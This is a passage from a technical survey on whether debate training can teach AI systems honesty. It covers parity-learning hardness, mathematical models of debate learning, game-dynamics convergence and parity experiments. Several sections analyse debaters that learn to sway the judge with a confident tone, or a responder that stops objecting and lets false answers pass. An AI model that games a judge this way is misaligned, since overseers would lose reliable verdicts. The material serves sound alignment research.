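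For general *n* and *k* there are at least (*n*/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> subsets, so the number of queries grows as *n*<sup>Ω(*k*)</sup>, meaning *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, as long as the tolerance isn't extremely fine. Reyzin credits Blum, Furst and others (1994) with the general theorem that a class containing *d* nearly uncorrelated functions needs at least (*d*τ² − 1)/2 queries. The number of queries is large even though about *k* log *n* examples contain enough information to identify the subset, which is around 40 examples for ten bits out of 50.

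A network with a million weights makes a million queries in one step, so the bound is daunting only because of how it grows. If any subset of the 50 bits might be the right one, the same calculation gives about 110,000 steps for this network. For 100 bits, it gives about 10<sup>20</sup> steps.

The difficulty extends beyond parity. Reyzin shows that a decision tree with *n* − 1 nodes can encode a parity of log *n* bits. The number of ways to choose those bits grows faster than any polynomial in *n*, so no SQ learner can efficiently learn decision trees of that size. Small logical formulas and finite automata (simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time) can also encode parities, so the same limit applies to them.

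### When training can see single examples

An average hides the individual examples only if it is coarse enough, and with a batch of one there is nothing to average. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on single examples can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. They choose the network's design and starting weights so that the updates carry out the steps of that algorithm. The starting weights can be constructed in a feasible amount of time and do not depend on the target.

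They also proved that the result fails for large batches with noisy gradients. Their bound on how far the trained network can beat guessing is

(*J*/σ) · (1/*m* + *C*)<sup>1/4</sup>

where σ is the size of the noise, *m* is the batch size, and *J* measures how much gradient the network would accumulate if it trained on random labels. *C* is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which for *k*-sparse parities is about one divided by the number of subsets. For ten bits out of 50 and an unlimited batch, the last factor is 0.003. With a batch of 1,000 it is 0.18, and since *J*/σ can easily be larger than 5, the bound no longer excludes anything. So the proof covers training on very large batches, where it shows that noisy gradient descent can learn random *k*-sparse parities efficiently only if *k* stays constant as *n* grows.

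*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size *b* and the precision ρ, which is the smallest difference the gradient calculation can register when every entry is between −1 and 1. If *b*ρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can match any method that learns from examples. If *b*ρ² is larger than a logarithmic factor, SGD can do no more than an SQ learner.

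The proof of the first half shows how a network can recover one example from an average. Suppose a batch has 1,000 examples, and the gradient contains the fraction of them that start with 0110. That fraction must be a multiple of 1/1,000, so a precise enough gradient gives the exact count. The method lengthens the starting string with each fresh batch until exactly one example in a batch matches, then reads off the rest of that example. To collect 60 examples of 50 bits with at most a 10% chance of failure, the formula requires about 300,000 batches. The network then has to carry out Gaussian elimination to find the subset.

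A batch of 1,000 requires a precision of about 13 binary digits, which isn't unusual. At that precision, the SQ limit would apply only once batches reached around 67 million examples, times the logarithmic factor. A great deal of ordinary training therefore falls outside the SQ limit, so the limit alone cannot show that such training must fail on parity. But ordinary training lacks the special starting point, in which the weights already encode a machine for extracting examples and solving equations, and no theorem here gives reason to think that random weights would turn into one.

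The escape also depends on correct labels. If a judge gives the wrong verdict at random in 5% of cases, Gaussian elimination on 50 examples works only when all 50 labels are right. The probability of that is about 8%, so a learner could keep retrying. With 1,000 bits and 1,000 examples, the probability is about 5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>. Reyzin reports that noisy parity is widely believed to have no efficient algorithm, and the best general algorithm in his survey, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes 2<sup>O(*n*/log *n*)</sup> steps. For sparse parities, Barak and colleagues note that even a very small amount of noise is believed to require *n*<sup>Ω(*k*)</sup> steps, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this. If these beliefs are right, even SGD that could imitate every other learning method would fail on such data. Human judges certainly make errors, although these are probably more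 systematic than coin flips.

### A fixed parity and a landscape without traps

The arguments so far apply only when the subset is unknown, because for any single subset a trivial algorithm outputs the right function. Yet networks are also hard to train in practice on the parity of all *n* bits, where there is only one candidate function and the variance bound is useless.

Shoshani and Shamir proved a result that covers this case. They consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and ordinary random starting weights, trained to raise the correlation between its output and the parity. Each training step follows the exact gradient plus some random noise. Unless the number of steps, the width or some other setting is exponentially large in *k*, the number of bits that count, the correlation almost certainly stays below *e*<sup>−*k*/18</sup>. This is because the gradient is exponentially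 small for nearly all weights, so the weights move almost as they would under noise alone. The gradient can be much larger if a hidden unit already gives equal weight to the bits that count and none to the rest, but random starting weights are almost never that close to a solution.

The constants in this theorem are loose. With noise of variance 1 and a network just wide enough to represent the parity, its conditions require well over a thousand bits, while real training runs fail at a few dozen. The theorem also covers only this simple type of network and this way of scoring it, so it doesn't directly apply to a language model.

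Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied where training gets stuck. People usually suspect a local minimum, a setting of the weights that small changes can only make worse. The paper examines tree tensor networks, a simplified model in which small units multiply and combine the outputs of their branches up to a single root. Such a network can represent any logical formula that uses each input once, including every parity, so the SQ limit applies to it. Yet at the points that matter most, where the weights are as small as they can be for the function they compute, every local minimum is a global one. They proved this for every target the network can represent, and a computer checked the proof.

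For parity, they instead found a very flat saddle point, a place where the slope is zero but some direction still leads down. At one such point, which they describe as having "halfway" learned the parity, moving the weights by a small distance *r* lowers the error by at most a constant times *r*<sup>*n*/2 + 1</sup>. For 64 bits that is the 33rd power, so a move of length 0.1 could lower the error by at most about 10<sup>−33</sup> times the constant. This casts some doubt on Buhl and colleagues' plan to treat diminishing returns as evidence of a local equilibrium, because here the returns nearly vanish at a point that is not locally optimal.

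### Functions that no efficient method can learn

Most gradient training struggles to learn parity without noise, though Gaussian elimination learns it easily. Cryptography supplies functions that should be hard for every method to learn. Abbe and colleagues observe that networks of moderate size can represent every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. If gradient descent always found the best weights, it could learn all of these functions. Learning them all is impossible under mild assumptions, such as the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them.

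Given a one-way function, cryptographers can build another function with a secret key, whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key. A network with the key stored in its weights can compute those outputs quickly. But if a training method could start without the key, see a feasible number of examples and then predict new outputs better than chance, it would distinguish the function from coin flips, which the construction rules out.

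This argument holds for any batch size or precision, and it holds with pretraining unless the pretraining data reveal the key. It is the most general of these negative results, but it is weak evidence about any particular task, because a function designed to look random is very unlike what people usually want a model to learn.

### A debate about fifty switches

The following illustration is the author's own. A building has 50 switches and one lamp. Ten of the switches control the lamp, and flipping any one of them switches it between on and off. Neither the debaters nor the judge know which ten. Each debate starts with the switches in new random positions, which everybody can see, and the question is whether the lamp is on. One debater answers, the other defends the opposite answer, and they argue for as long as they like. The judge then looks at the lamp and gives a reward of 1 to whoever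 was right and 0 to the other.

The true answer is the parity of an unknown set of ten switches out of 50, reversed if the lamp is on when all the switches are off. The honest strategy is to name the ten switches, count how many are up, and state the answer that follows. A network needs about eleven hidden units to do this, and the argument is easy to follow.

Suppose the first debater begins by picking ten switches at random and answering according to their parity. With the correct set it always wins. With any other set, even one that has nine switches right, it wins half the time. If it picks the correct set with probability *q*, its expected reward is therefore

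1/2 + *q*/2

and at the start *q* is about one in ten billion. A policy usually gives each option a score and converts the scores to probabilities. In that case, the slope of the reward with respect to the score of the correct set is *q*(1 − *q*)/2, or about 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. Winning a debate is hardly evidence of anything, because wrong sets win every second one. The opponent's arguments don't help either, since it knows no more about the wiring than the first debater does.

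Now suppose that a confident tone sometimes sways the judge, raising the debater's chance of winning by two percentage points. If the debater sounds confident half the time, the slope towards confidence is 0.02 × ½ × ½ = 0.005, which is a hundred million times steeper than the slope towards the correct set of switches. Training would make the debater sound confident long before it made any progress on the wiring, even though knowing the wiring is worth 25 times as much.

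The example depends heavily on the judge checking only the final answer. If a debater could ask the judge to flip one switch and watch the lamp, 50 flips would reveal all the wiring. Many debate protocols let the judge check a single disputed step, so the example shows a danger of rewarding outcomes alone, not of debate in general. Similar failures happen with real language models. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) found in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* that standard reinforcement learning made no progress on a chain of linked parities when only a fully correct output earned the full reward.

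### How much worst cases matter

Most people who train neural networks would object that nobody needs a model to find a hidden parity. Furman and colleagues themselves call such worst-case results "clearly unrealistic" given how well deep learning works. Practical tasks must have some property that parity lacks, but theorists can only partly explain what it is.

Partial credit is one plausible candidate for what makes a function learnable. Furman and colleagues mention work by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz on functions built from small logical steps, in which the learnable ones have intermediate results that correlate with the final answer. In the lamp example, knowing nine of the ten switches doesn't help. In most real arguments, a debater that notices half of the other side's mistakes will win more often than one that notices none, and gradient descent can learn from that difference. The debate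 about the sum of a list falls somewhere in between, because a responder benefits from being able to check some of the figures unless the proposer hides its whole error in one entry.

The theorems about gradient training also mostly assume random or otherwise uninformed starting weights, whereas a debater is normally a language model already trained on a lot of text. This difference matters because Abbe and Sandon's positive result shows that the choice of starting weights can determine whether training learns nothing or everything that is efficiently learnable. A pretrained model might well recognise the lamp puzzle as a parity problem. If it had a few dozen past debates in its context, it could write out the Gaussian elimination and name the switches without any change to its weights. Whether it would have those debates in its context depends on how developers set up the training.

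Some of these results hold beyond the worst case. The variance bound applies to the average subset, and Shoshani and Shamir's theorem applies to every sufficiently large one. Parity may be an unusual kind of function, but most parity functions are hard for gradient training to learn.

The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that debate training will typically fail in this way, but it doesn't show that training will find an honest strategy whenever one is optimal. Showing that requires some further fact about the questions, the reward or the pretrained model. Pretraining is less certain to help on the questions that debate is for, because people cannot answer them and so have written down few correct solutions for a model to learn from.

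## Mathematical models of learning through debate

In the proofs about parity, the learner sees the right answer to every training question, whereas a debater sees only the judge's verdict, which may be wrong if the debaters argued badly. Lechner and colleagues treat the debaters as learners and count the mistakes the debaters make before learning what the judge accepts.

### A judge whose rule the debaters must learn

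Their model runs for *T* rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. A yes-or-no question arrives.
2. The proposer states an answer.
3. The proposer and the responder exchange a fixed number of arguments, each from a finite list.
4. The judge applies a fixed rule to the question and the arguments, and announces yes or no.

The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be following, but not which one the judge follows. The rule determines the truth much as in the 2018 proof. With one exchange, the true answer is the one for which the proposer has an argument that makes the judge announce it whatever the responder replies. So the verdict is right when the proposer defends the truth perfectly, but may be wrong when the proposer argues badly. A round counts as a mistake if the proposer's answer is false, whoever wins, and nobody tells the debaters which rounds were mistakes.

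### The fewest mistakes possible

Suppose first that the debaters cooperate, choosing the answer and all the arguments together to make few mistakes. An adversary picks the questions and the verdicts. The adversary doesn't have to choose a rule in advance, but at least one rule in the set must fit all the verdicts so far.

All the possible courses of such a contest form a tree, with a branch for each answer and exchange of arguments that the debaters could choose. At the end of a branch, several rules may still fit the verdicts, and the one that counts is the rule under which the debaters have made the most mistakes. The debaters head for the branch where this number is smallest, while the adversary chooses the tree that makes it as large as possible:

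dimension = max over trees, min over branches, max over fitting rules (mistakes on that branch)

(Strictly, the first maximum is a supremum, since the numbers may grow without limit.) Lechner and colleagues call this the debate learning dimension. Their Theorem 4 states that this dimension is exactly the smallest limit on mistakes that cooperating, deterministic debaters can guarantee. If the dimension is infinite, they can't guarantee any limit. In ordinary online learning, a learner sees the label after each guess and can forget its past errors. Here it has to keep a separate tally of errors for every rule that is still possible.

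One of their constructions shows that a strategy can be easy to carry out but hard for any method to find. It has a single question and a list of 20 arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge always says no, or the answer is yes and exactly one of the 20 arguments, from either debater, makes the judge say yes. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they may need ten rounds to find out which case they are in. Until then, the best they can do is answer yes half the time and no half the time, which leads to five mistakes. With *N* arguments they make *N*/4 mistakes, so a list of a million arguments leads to 250,000, even though the honest strategy is to say one particular sentence. Real arguments resemble each other, and a language model would not try them as unrelated items, so the construction does not predict how many mistakes real training would involve.

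A small dimension limits how many mistakes the optimal learner makes, but not how much computation it needs. The optimal learner in the proof chooses each move by searching through all the trees that could follow. The lamp with 50 switches has about 20 billion possible wirings. A learner that always gives the answer most of the remaining wirings agree on would make at most 34 mistakes, since each mistake rules out at least half of them, but gradient training might still never find the right wiring.

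### A responder that stops objecting

When the debaters compete for the usual reward, the proposer loses a round if the verdict differs from its answer, and the responder loses if the verdict matches that answer. Lechner and colleagues ask what happens if each side minimises its worst-case losses, and they answer with a tiny example in their Theorem 9.

The same question comes up in every round. The proposer has two arguments, one sound and one unsound. If it uses the sound one, the judge announces the truth whatever the responder says; otherwise, the judge announces whichever answer the responder's reply favours. The truth may be yes or no, and either argument may be the sound one, so the proposer has four combinations of answer and argument to try.

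An optimal proposer starts with a random combination, keeps it while it wins, and never uses it again after it loses. The right combination is equally likely to be tried first, second, third or fourth, so the proposer loses at most (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5 rounds on average.

The responder's worst case is a proposer that has the true answer and the sound argument from the start. The responder then loses all *T* rounds whatever it does. Every responder strategy is therefore equally good by this criterion, including always endorsing the proposer's answer. The table compares that strategy with always objecting.

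| Proposer's combination | Responder endorses | Responder objects |
|---|---|---|
| True answer, sound argument | Proposer wins and stays | Proposer wins and stays |
| True answer, unsound argument | Proposer wins and stays | Proposer loses and moves on |
| False answer, sound argument | Proposer loses and moves on | Proposer loses and moves on |
| False answer, unsound argument | Proposer wins and stays wrong | Proposer loses and moves on |

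With the endorsing responder, a quarter of all runs start in the bottom row and never leave it, which gives the theorem's figure of at least *T*/4 mistakes on average. The exact average is nearer *T*/3, because another quarter of runs start with the false answer and the sound argument, lose once, and then have a one-in-three chance of landing in the bottom row. The example is unpleasant because the training record would look so good. Over 1,000 rounds, the proposer makes an average of about 333 mistakes but loses an average of only 0.25 debates.

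The remedy is to count only the losses that the responder could have avoided. A round is irrefutable if the proposer has given the true answer and arguments that no reply can defeat. The responder's regret is the number of its losses minus the number of irrefutable rounds. The objecting responder has zero regret, and against it the proposer soon runs out of wrong combinations. The proposer loses 1.5 rounds on average but makes only one mistake on average, since one of the three wrong combinations contains the true answer. In general, the total number of mistakes cannot exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets, because an irrefutable round is never a mistake and every other round adds one to one debater's regret.

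I doubt that this is a defect of the zero-sum reward

 itself. Developers don't train a responder on its worst case. They reward it for the debates it actually plays, and in the bottom row of the table a responder that objects wins every round. In a debate with one exchange, the proposer has already made the round irrefutable or not before the responder speaks, so subtracting those rounds would leave the responder's gradient unchanged. The example is better read as a picture of the aftermath if a responder loses its skill for some other reason, such as the forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared.

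### What cooperation gives up

According to Theorem 10, even regret is not a sufficient guide. In the theorem's example, the judge always tells the truth about one special question, whatever the debaters say. There are also infinitely many other questions, and the answer to each is no. For each of these, the proposer must choose between two arguments, only one of which withstands an objection, and nothing about the question indicates which. Against a responder that always objects, the proposer loses half of these debates despite giving the right answer, and no proposer can do better if every question is new.

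Every proposer's worst-case regret is thus at least *T*/2. A proposer that makes a new guess each time the special question comes up has a worst-case regret of exactly *T*/2, so it counts as optimal. If only the special question comes up, this proposer makes *T*/2 mistakes, whereas cooperating debaters would make at most one, because the first verdict reveals the answer.

Lechner and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as a case where learning is impossible for adversarial debaters. A proposer that repeats the judge's first verdict on the special question is also optimal by their criterion, and it makes at most one mistake even though the responder opposes it throughout, so opposition did not cause the failure. The theorem proves that minimising worst-case regret does not guarantee learning. Almost any training method would learn a signal as consistent as the judge's verdict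 on that question.

The paper suggests training debaters to cooperate as a promising and little-explored option, but it is hard to see what the reward would be. The cooperating debaters in the theorems minimise their mistakes by calculating from the set of possible rules, and nobody in the protocol can observe those mistakes. The obvious substitute is to reward both debaters when the verdict matches their answer. In the four-combination example, a false answer, an unsound argument and a responder that endorses them would earn a perfect reward. Cooperation in this model requires debaters to act in good faith already, which is what debate is supposed to achieve by including an opponent, since developers can't assume good faith.

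### When the judge gets some verdicts wrong

Ordinary online learning is robust to bad labels. If *k* labels are wrong, the best methods make about *k* mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly, so over a long run their error rate falls to the rate of wrong labels. Learning from verdicts is much less robust to errors, even when the debaters cooperate.

If the judge in the example with 20 arguments may wrongly say no up to *k* times, the debaters must see an argument fail *k* + 1 times before they can rule it out. Lechner and colleagues prove that the average number of mistakes is then at least about *k* times the dimension, so ten wrong verdicts lead to about 50 mistakes. They also give a method whose average number of mistakes is at most 16 times that product. It runs 4*k* copies of the optimal learner and gives the answer that most copies produce. In each round, one copy chosen at random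 picks the arguments and receives the verdict, so wrong verdicts can spoil at most a quarter of the copies.

A second example shows how the judge's errors combine with the debaters' own. All questions share one unknown answer. Each question has four possible exchanges of arguments, one of which misleads the judge. Debaters who argue at random get a correct verdict three times out of four, and by going with the majority of past verdicts they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the run. If the judge also announces the false answer in a random third of the rounds, verdicts are correct with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then carry no information about the answer, so false announcements in only a third of the rounds make any strategy err in half of them, however long the run.

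How bad this is in practice depends on how often the arguments themselves are misleading. If only one exchange in a hundred were misleading, the same judge would still be right 66% of the time, and the majority of past verdicts would soon be reliable. A consistent bias would be worse than random errors, because if the judge always fell for a certain kind of argument, *k* would grow with the number of rounds and the bound would no longer be useful.

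### If finding the best argument were free

By contrast, two earlier models assume that the search for good arguments is already solved. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as one fixed game that the debaters play repeatedly. The game's payoff table has a row for every statement one debater could make and a column for every statement the other could make, so statements of *n* bits give *N* = 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows.

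A debater's regret is the gap between their total payoff and what they would have received by always playing the best single statement in hindsight. When both debaters have low regret, their average play converges to an equilibrium. The standard methods keep a weight for every row, which is infeasible with 2<sup>1000</sup> rows. Chen and colleagues therefore assume an oracle that takes everything the opponent has played and returns the best reply in a single step.

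An exact oracle is not enough, because in the worst case an efficient method that relies on it still has regret of order √*N*. The method works if the oracle first adds random noise to each statement's score, which makes the debater harder to exploit. Regret then grows only as √(*T* ln *N*). For statements of 1,000 bits, ln *N* is 693, so ignoring constants, the regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds.

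Buzaglo and colleagues also assume that only a small hidden set of *r* statements is good, meaning that each of them beats every statement outside the set whatever the opponent does. Their algorithm collects best replies from the oracle, all of which must belong to the hidden set, and then learns only among those. Its swap regret, a stricter measure that also counts what the debater would have gained by replacing one statement with another every time it made it, grows as √(*T r*³ log *r*) and doesn't depend on *N*. With 1,000 good statements, the bound becomes meaningful after roughly seven billion rounds. The hidden set represents something like grammatical and relevant sentences, and it would also include fluent lies that score well.

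These proofs rely almost entirely on the oracle. In the interval argument about RSA-2048, a single oracle call would have to identify which half of the interval contains a factor. Lechner and colleagues object that the debaters in these models never have to learn what the judge accepts, and that the models assume the equilibrium answer is correct.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small test with GPT-3.5 in all the roles, on 100 reading-comprehension questions where only the debaters saw the text. The judge reached the correct answer more often when they added noise to its scores and sampled the debaters' statements at random than when they used no randomness (*p* = 0.045, one-sided). This combination was the best of three variants, and the experiment changed no model's weights, so it provides very little evidence about training.

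### Average play and the latest network

These results apply to play averaged over training, not to the latest network. A simplified debate about the sum of a two-entry list shows how much the two can differ. The proposer always misstates one entry, choosing the left one with probability 1/2 + *x*, and the responder points to the left entry with probability 1/2 + *y*. The responder wins if it points to the misstated entry, which happens with probability 1/2 + 2*xy*. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0.

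If *x* is positive, the responder gains by raising *y*. Once *y* is positive, the proposer gains by lowering *x*, and once *x* is negative, the responder gains by lowering *y*. With infinitely small steps, the pair (*x*, *y*) circles the equilibrium, but with finite steps it spirals outwards. If each step changes *x* and *y* by a tenth of the other's value, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 64% in 100 steps. The average over a full circle is still close to the equilibrium, but stopping training at a random moment leaves a lopsided responder. Gradient play can cycle like this and still have low regret. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves a regret of order √*T* for gradient play that cycles.

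Using a neural network to compute each move's probability does not by itself ensure that training reaches an equilibrium. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, studied games in which each player's weights pass through a smooth function before they determine its moves. They proved that in games with two moves per player and a mixed equilibrium, play typically returns to where it started, again with infinitely small steps. They also constructed cases where training stops at a point that is not an equilibrium of the underlying game, because one player's function has a local optimum there.

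Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that it is PPAD-hard to find even a point where neither player can gain by a small move. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, extended the result even to quadratic payoffs. By contrast, when training minimizes a single loss function, each step can at least measurably reduce the loss. Both hardness results concern worst cases, like the results for parity, and nobody has shown that debates resemble those cases.

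The usual way to prevent cycling is to penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes two versions of this penalty. Magnetic mirror descent keeps the reference fixed and is proven to reach only a softened equilibrium, in which worse options keep some probability. Regularised Nash dynamics resets the reference to the current policy from time to time and reaches an exact equilibrium.

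The softening matters for debate because the reward for honesty can be very small. Suppose the reference policy gives two options equal probability and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. In the debate about eight numbers with a responder that points at random, the reward difference is one eighth, which makes the honest option about 3.5 times as likely as the other. With a list of a million numbers, the difference is one millionth, and the two options remain almost equally likely.

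Experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) measured the exact exploitability of trained players in five large games. Over 7,000 training runs, specialised game-solving methods failed to beat generic policy gradients. *EMAgnet* (2026) attributes this result to running the policy gradients with strong regularisation. Cycling therefore looks like a manageable engineering problem when the rules supply an exact reward and researchers can measure exploitability, but debates before a human judge meet neither condition.

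Honest debate has its own problem with ties, where different strategies earn a player the same payoff. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (2020) that under a large family of learning rules, an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby play only if it is strict, meaning that each player has exactly one best reply. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos found the same in *Survival of the strictest* (2021) for players who see only noisy payoffs. The honest equilibrium of the sum game is not strict, because a truthful proposer beats careful and careless responders alike. The 2020 proof excludes ties of this kind, but they allow the responder's skill to fade.

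Ties also slow learning before play reaches the equilibrium. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) studied players who observe only their own payoffs. The closer one player comes to its equilibrium strategy, the less difference the other player's choices make, and the less that player can learn from them. So after *T* rounds, the gap between the latest policies and an equilibrium can shrink no faster than *T*<sup>−1/4</sup> in general, while for average policies it shrinks as *T*<sup>−1/2</sup>. Leaving constants aside, reaching a gap of 1% takes 10,000 rounds for the average policy and at least 100 million for the latest. Debaters do read each other's statements, and Fiegel and colleagues note that a player who sees the opponent's moves could estimate the whole payoff table and recover the faster rate. That is practical when each player has two moves, but not in debate,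 where the table would need a row for every possible statement.

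## Experiments with networks that learn parity from final answers alone

Experiments on parity train real neural networks, which the mathematical models of debate do not contain, but these experiments involve no debate. The networks learn from the final answer alone, as the debaters do in the example with 50 switches.

### Small parities that networks do learn

Gradient descent learns parity when the answer depends on very few of the bits. Barak and colleagues trained networks on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four affected the answer, with fresh examples in every batch. Their fifteen main designs included two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units and single neurons whose output oscillates as their input increases. They tried three loss functions, three kinds of random starting weights and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one of four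 learning rates gave perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs.

A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, also learned these parities, but less reliably. It needed batches of at least 16 examples and the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. With plain stochastic gradient descent, it learned only a few of the smallest cases.

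The number of steps grew roughly as *n*<sup>α*k*</sup>, where α is a small constant that depends on the design. This has the same form as the proven *n*<sup>Ω(*k*)</sup> limit on statistical query learners, so the networks did nearly as well as that limit allows. The exponent was larger for longer strings. Amani and colleagues cite a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need at least about *n*<sup>*k*−1</sup> steps on fresh examples. Ignoring constants, that is 2,500 steps for three bits out of 50 and about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> for ten. Training on verdicts alone might well find an honest strategy that depends on two or three hidden facts, but it almost certainly would not find one that depends on ten.

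### A signal that grows while the loss stays flat

Training does not appear to find the right subset by luck. If it did, a few runs would succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million runs. Extra hidden units would also help, because each would be another chance to hit on the right subset. Barak and colleagues tried up to three million hidden units on parities of three bits, and beyond a certain width the typical training time stopped falling. The main benefit of the extra width was that very slow runs became rarer.

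The first gradient already differs between the bits that count and the bits that don't. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 is active when most of the bits are +1. The gradient for a bit's weight depends on the average of the label times that bit, taken over the strings that activate the unit. If the bit counts, multiplying by it cancels it out of the label, which leaves the parity of the other *k* − 1 bits that count. If it doesn't count, the result is a parity of *k* + 1 bits. Both parities are slightly correlated with whether most bits are +1, but the smaller one more strongly. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

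When parity depends on four of 51 bits, the standard formula for the majority function gives an average gradient of about 0.0011 for the weights that matter and 0.00007 for the rest. Each example contributes −1, 0 or +1 to each weight's gradient, so noise hides the difference at first. Over many examples, the noise partly cancels and the signal accumulates. If the weights stay near their starting values, the signal is as large as the noise after about 380,000 examples.

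The proof that ordinary two-layer networks converge assumes very large batches and starting weights of exactly +1 or −1. Barak and colleagues measured gaps of similar size with other starting weights, so the mechanism probably also works outside the cases the proof covers.

Meanwhile, the predictions remain no better than chance, because the important weights are still too small to outweigh the others. Barak and colleagues prove this for an idealised network that multiplies *k* weighted sums together, each over a separate block of bits in which only one bit matters. The gradient for each important weight is the product of the other important weights. If they all start equal to *v*, then *v* grows at the rate *v*<sup>*k*−1</sup>, while the unimportant weights don't change on average. The table shows this growth for four blocks of 100 bits, with every weight starting at 1. Times are given as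 a fraction of the time *v* takes to grow without limit.

| Share of training time | Important weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 75% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 96% | 5 | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.75% | 20 | 92% |

### Slow learning or failure

After 90% of the training time this run needs, its accuracy curve still looks the same as that of a network that will never learn, so someone watching only the accuracy would have no reason to continue. Barak and colleagues stopped at 100,000 steps and recorded the runs that had not yet learned as failures, though some may have needed longer.

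In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained a transformer to compute the parity of nine bits in an 18-bit string, and the results show how much the stopping point can matter. Paren varied the number of distinct training examples and used two training budgets, one fixed at 10,000 steps and one proportional to the number of examples.

| Distinct examples | Training / test accuracy after 10,000 steps | Steps in the growing budget | Training / test accuracy after those steps |
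|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 3,000 | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 10,000 | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 30,000 | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100,000 | 100% / 100% |

With 80,000 examples, the network was still guessing after 10,000 steps, even on its training data, but perfect after 100,000. (The two budgets coincide for 8,000 examples, so the difference in that row gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.)

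The table also shows that more varied data can slow a transformer's learning. After 10,000 steps, the best test result came from 8,000 examples, and a network that never saw the same example twice learned nothing. The growing budget reduced the slowdown but did not eliminate it. On strings of 22 bits, the transformer fitted 90% of 24,000 examples in 30,000 steps, but only 77% of 240,000 examples in 300,000 steps. Paren suggests that varied data make the gradient noisier, but has not tested this. Feedforward networks, which have no attention mechanism, improved with more data. The two types of network also differed in size, learning rate and regularisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

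Progress during a plateau can sometimes be measured in other ways. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, and its growth distinguished real learning from training on noise. Computing this measure doesn't require knowing the subset, but they chose it because they understood how the gradients of a parity behave. Developers of a debate system would need a comparable measure for a strategy they cannot describe in advance.

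Training accuracy can mislead in the other direction when a network reuses a small set of examples. In some of Barak and colleagues' runs, a network with 100 hidden units fitted its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new strings, then began to generalise much later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. It occurred only for intermediate numbers of examples and depended on weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. More weight decay helped networks generalise from fewer examples, but too much stopped them from learning at all. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) compares optimisers that might shorten the delay, on parities of two bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50.

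### Why long parities are hard for transformers

Computing the parity of a whole string poses a problem for transformers because attention, which combines information from different positions, takes weighted averages. If attention weights *n* bits equally, flipping one bit moves the average by only about 1/*n*, yet that flip must reverse the answer. The network therefore has to amplify tiny differences, either with large weights or through layer normalisation, which rescales activations and can divide by a very small number.

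*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that a transformer's solution to parity is fragile. The proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For a string of *n* bits, this is *n* for the parity of the whole string, about √*n* for a majority vote, and *k* for the parity of *k* of the bits. If a wide transformer computes the full parity, then on long enough strings even a tiny random change to its weights shifts its output by an average squared amount close to 1, about as much as replacing every answer of +1 or −1 with 0. A good solution therefore occupies a very small region of the possible weights, and the error rises steeply around it.

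In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, this steepness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and two other simple functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In the average of 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings, the steepness rose sharply at the same moment the loss fell.

Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that didn't converge, so these results describe the solutions training found, not how often it found one. The theorem concerns the limit of very long strings and the shape of the loss landscape, and it doesn't prove that gradient descent will miss the steep region. It covers encoders, which read the whole string at once, whereas most language models read from left to right. The theorem predicts no increase in difficulty with string length for a parity of a fixed number of bits. Writing out intermediate steps removes the steepness even for the full parity.

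Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, connected steepness to errors on new inputs. For functions that add up several parities of equal size, the leading steepness term in their error bound grows in proportion to the number of parities times the cube of the number of bits in each. Going from two-bit parities to the same number of four-bit parities therefore multiplies that term by eight.

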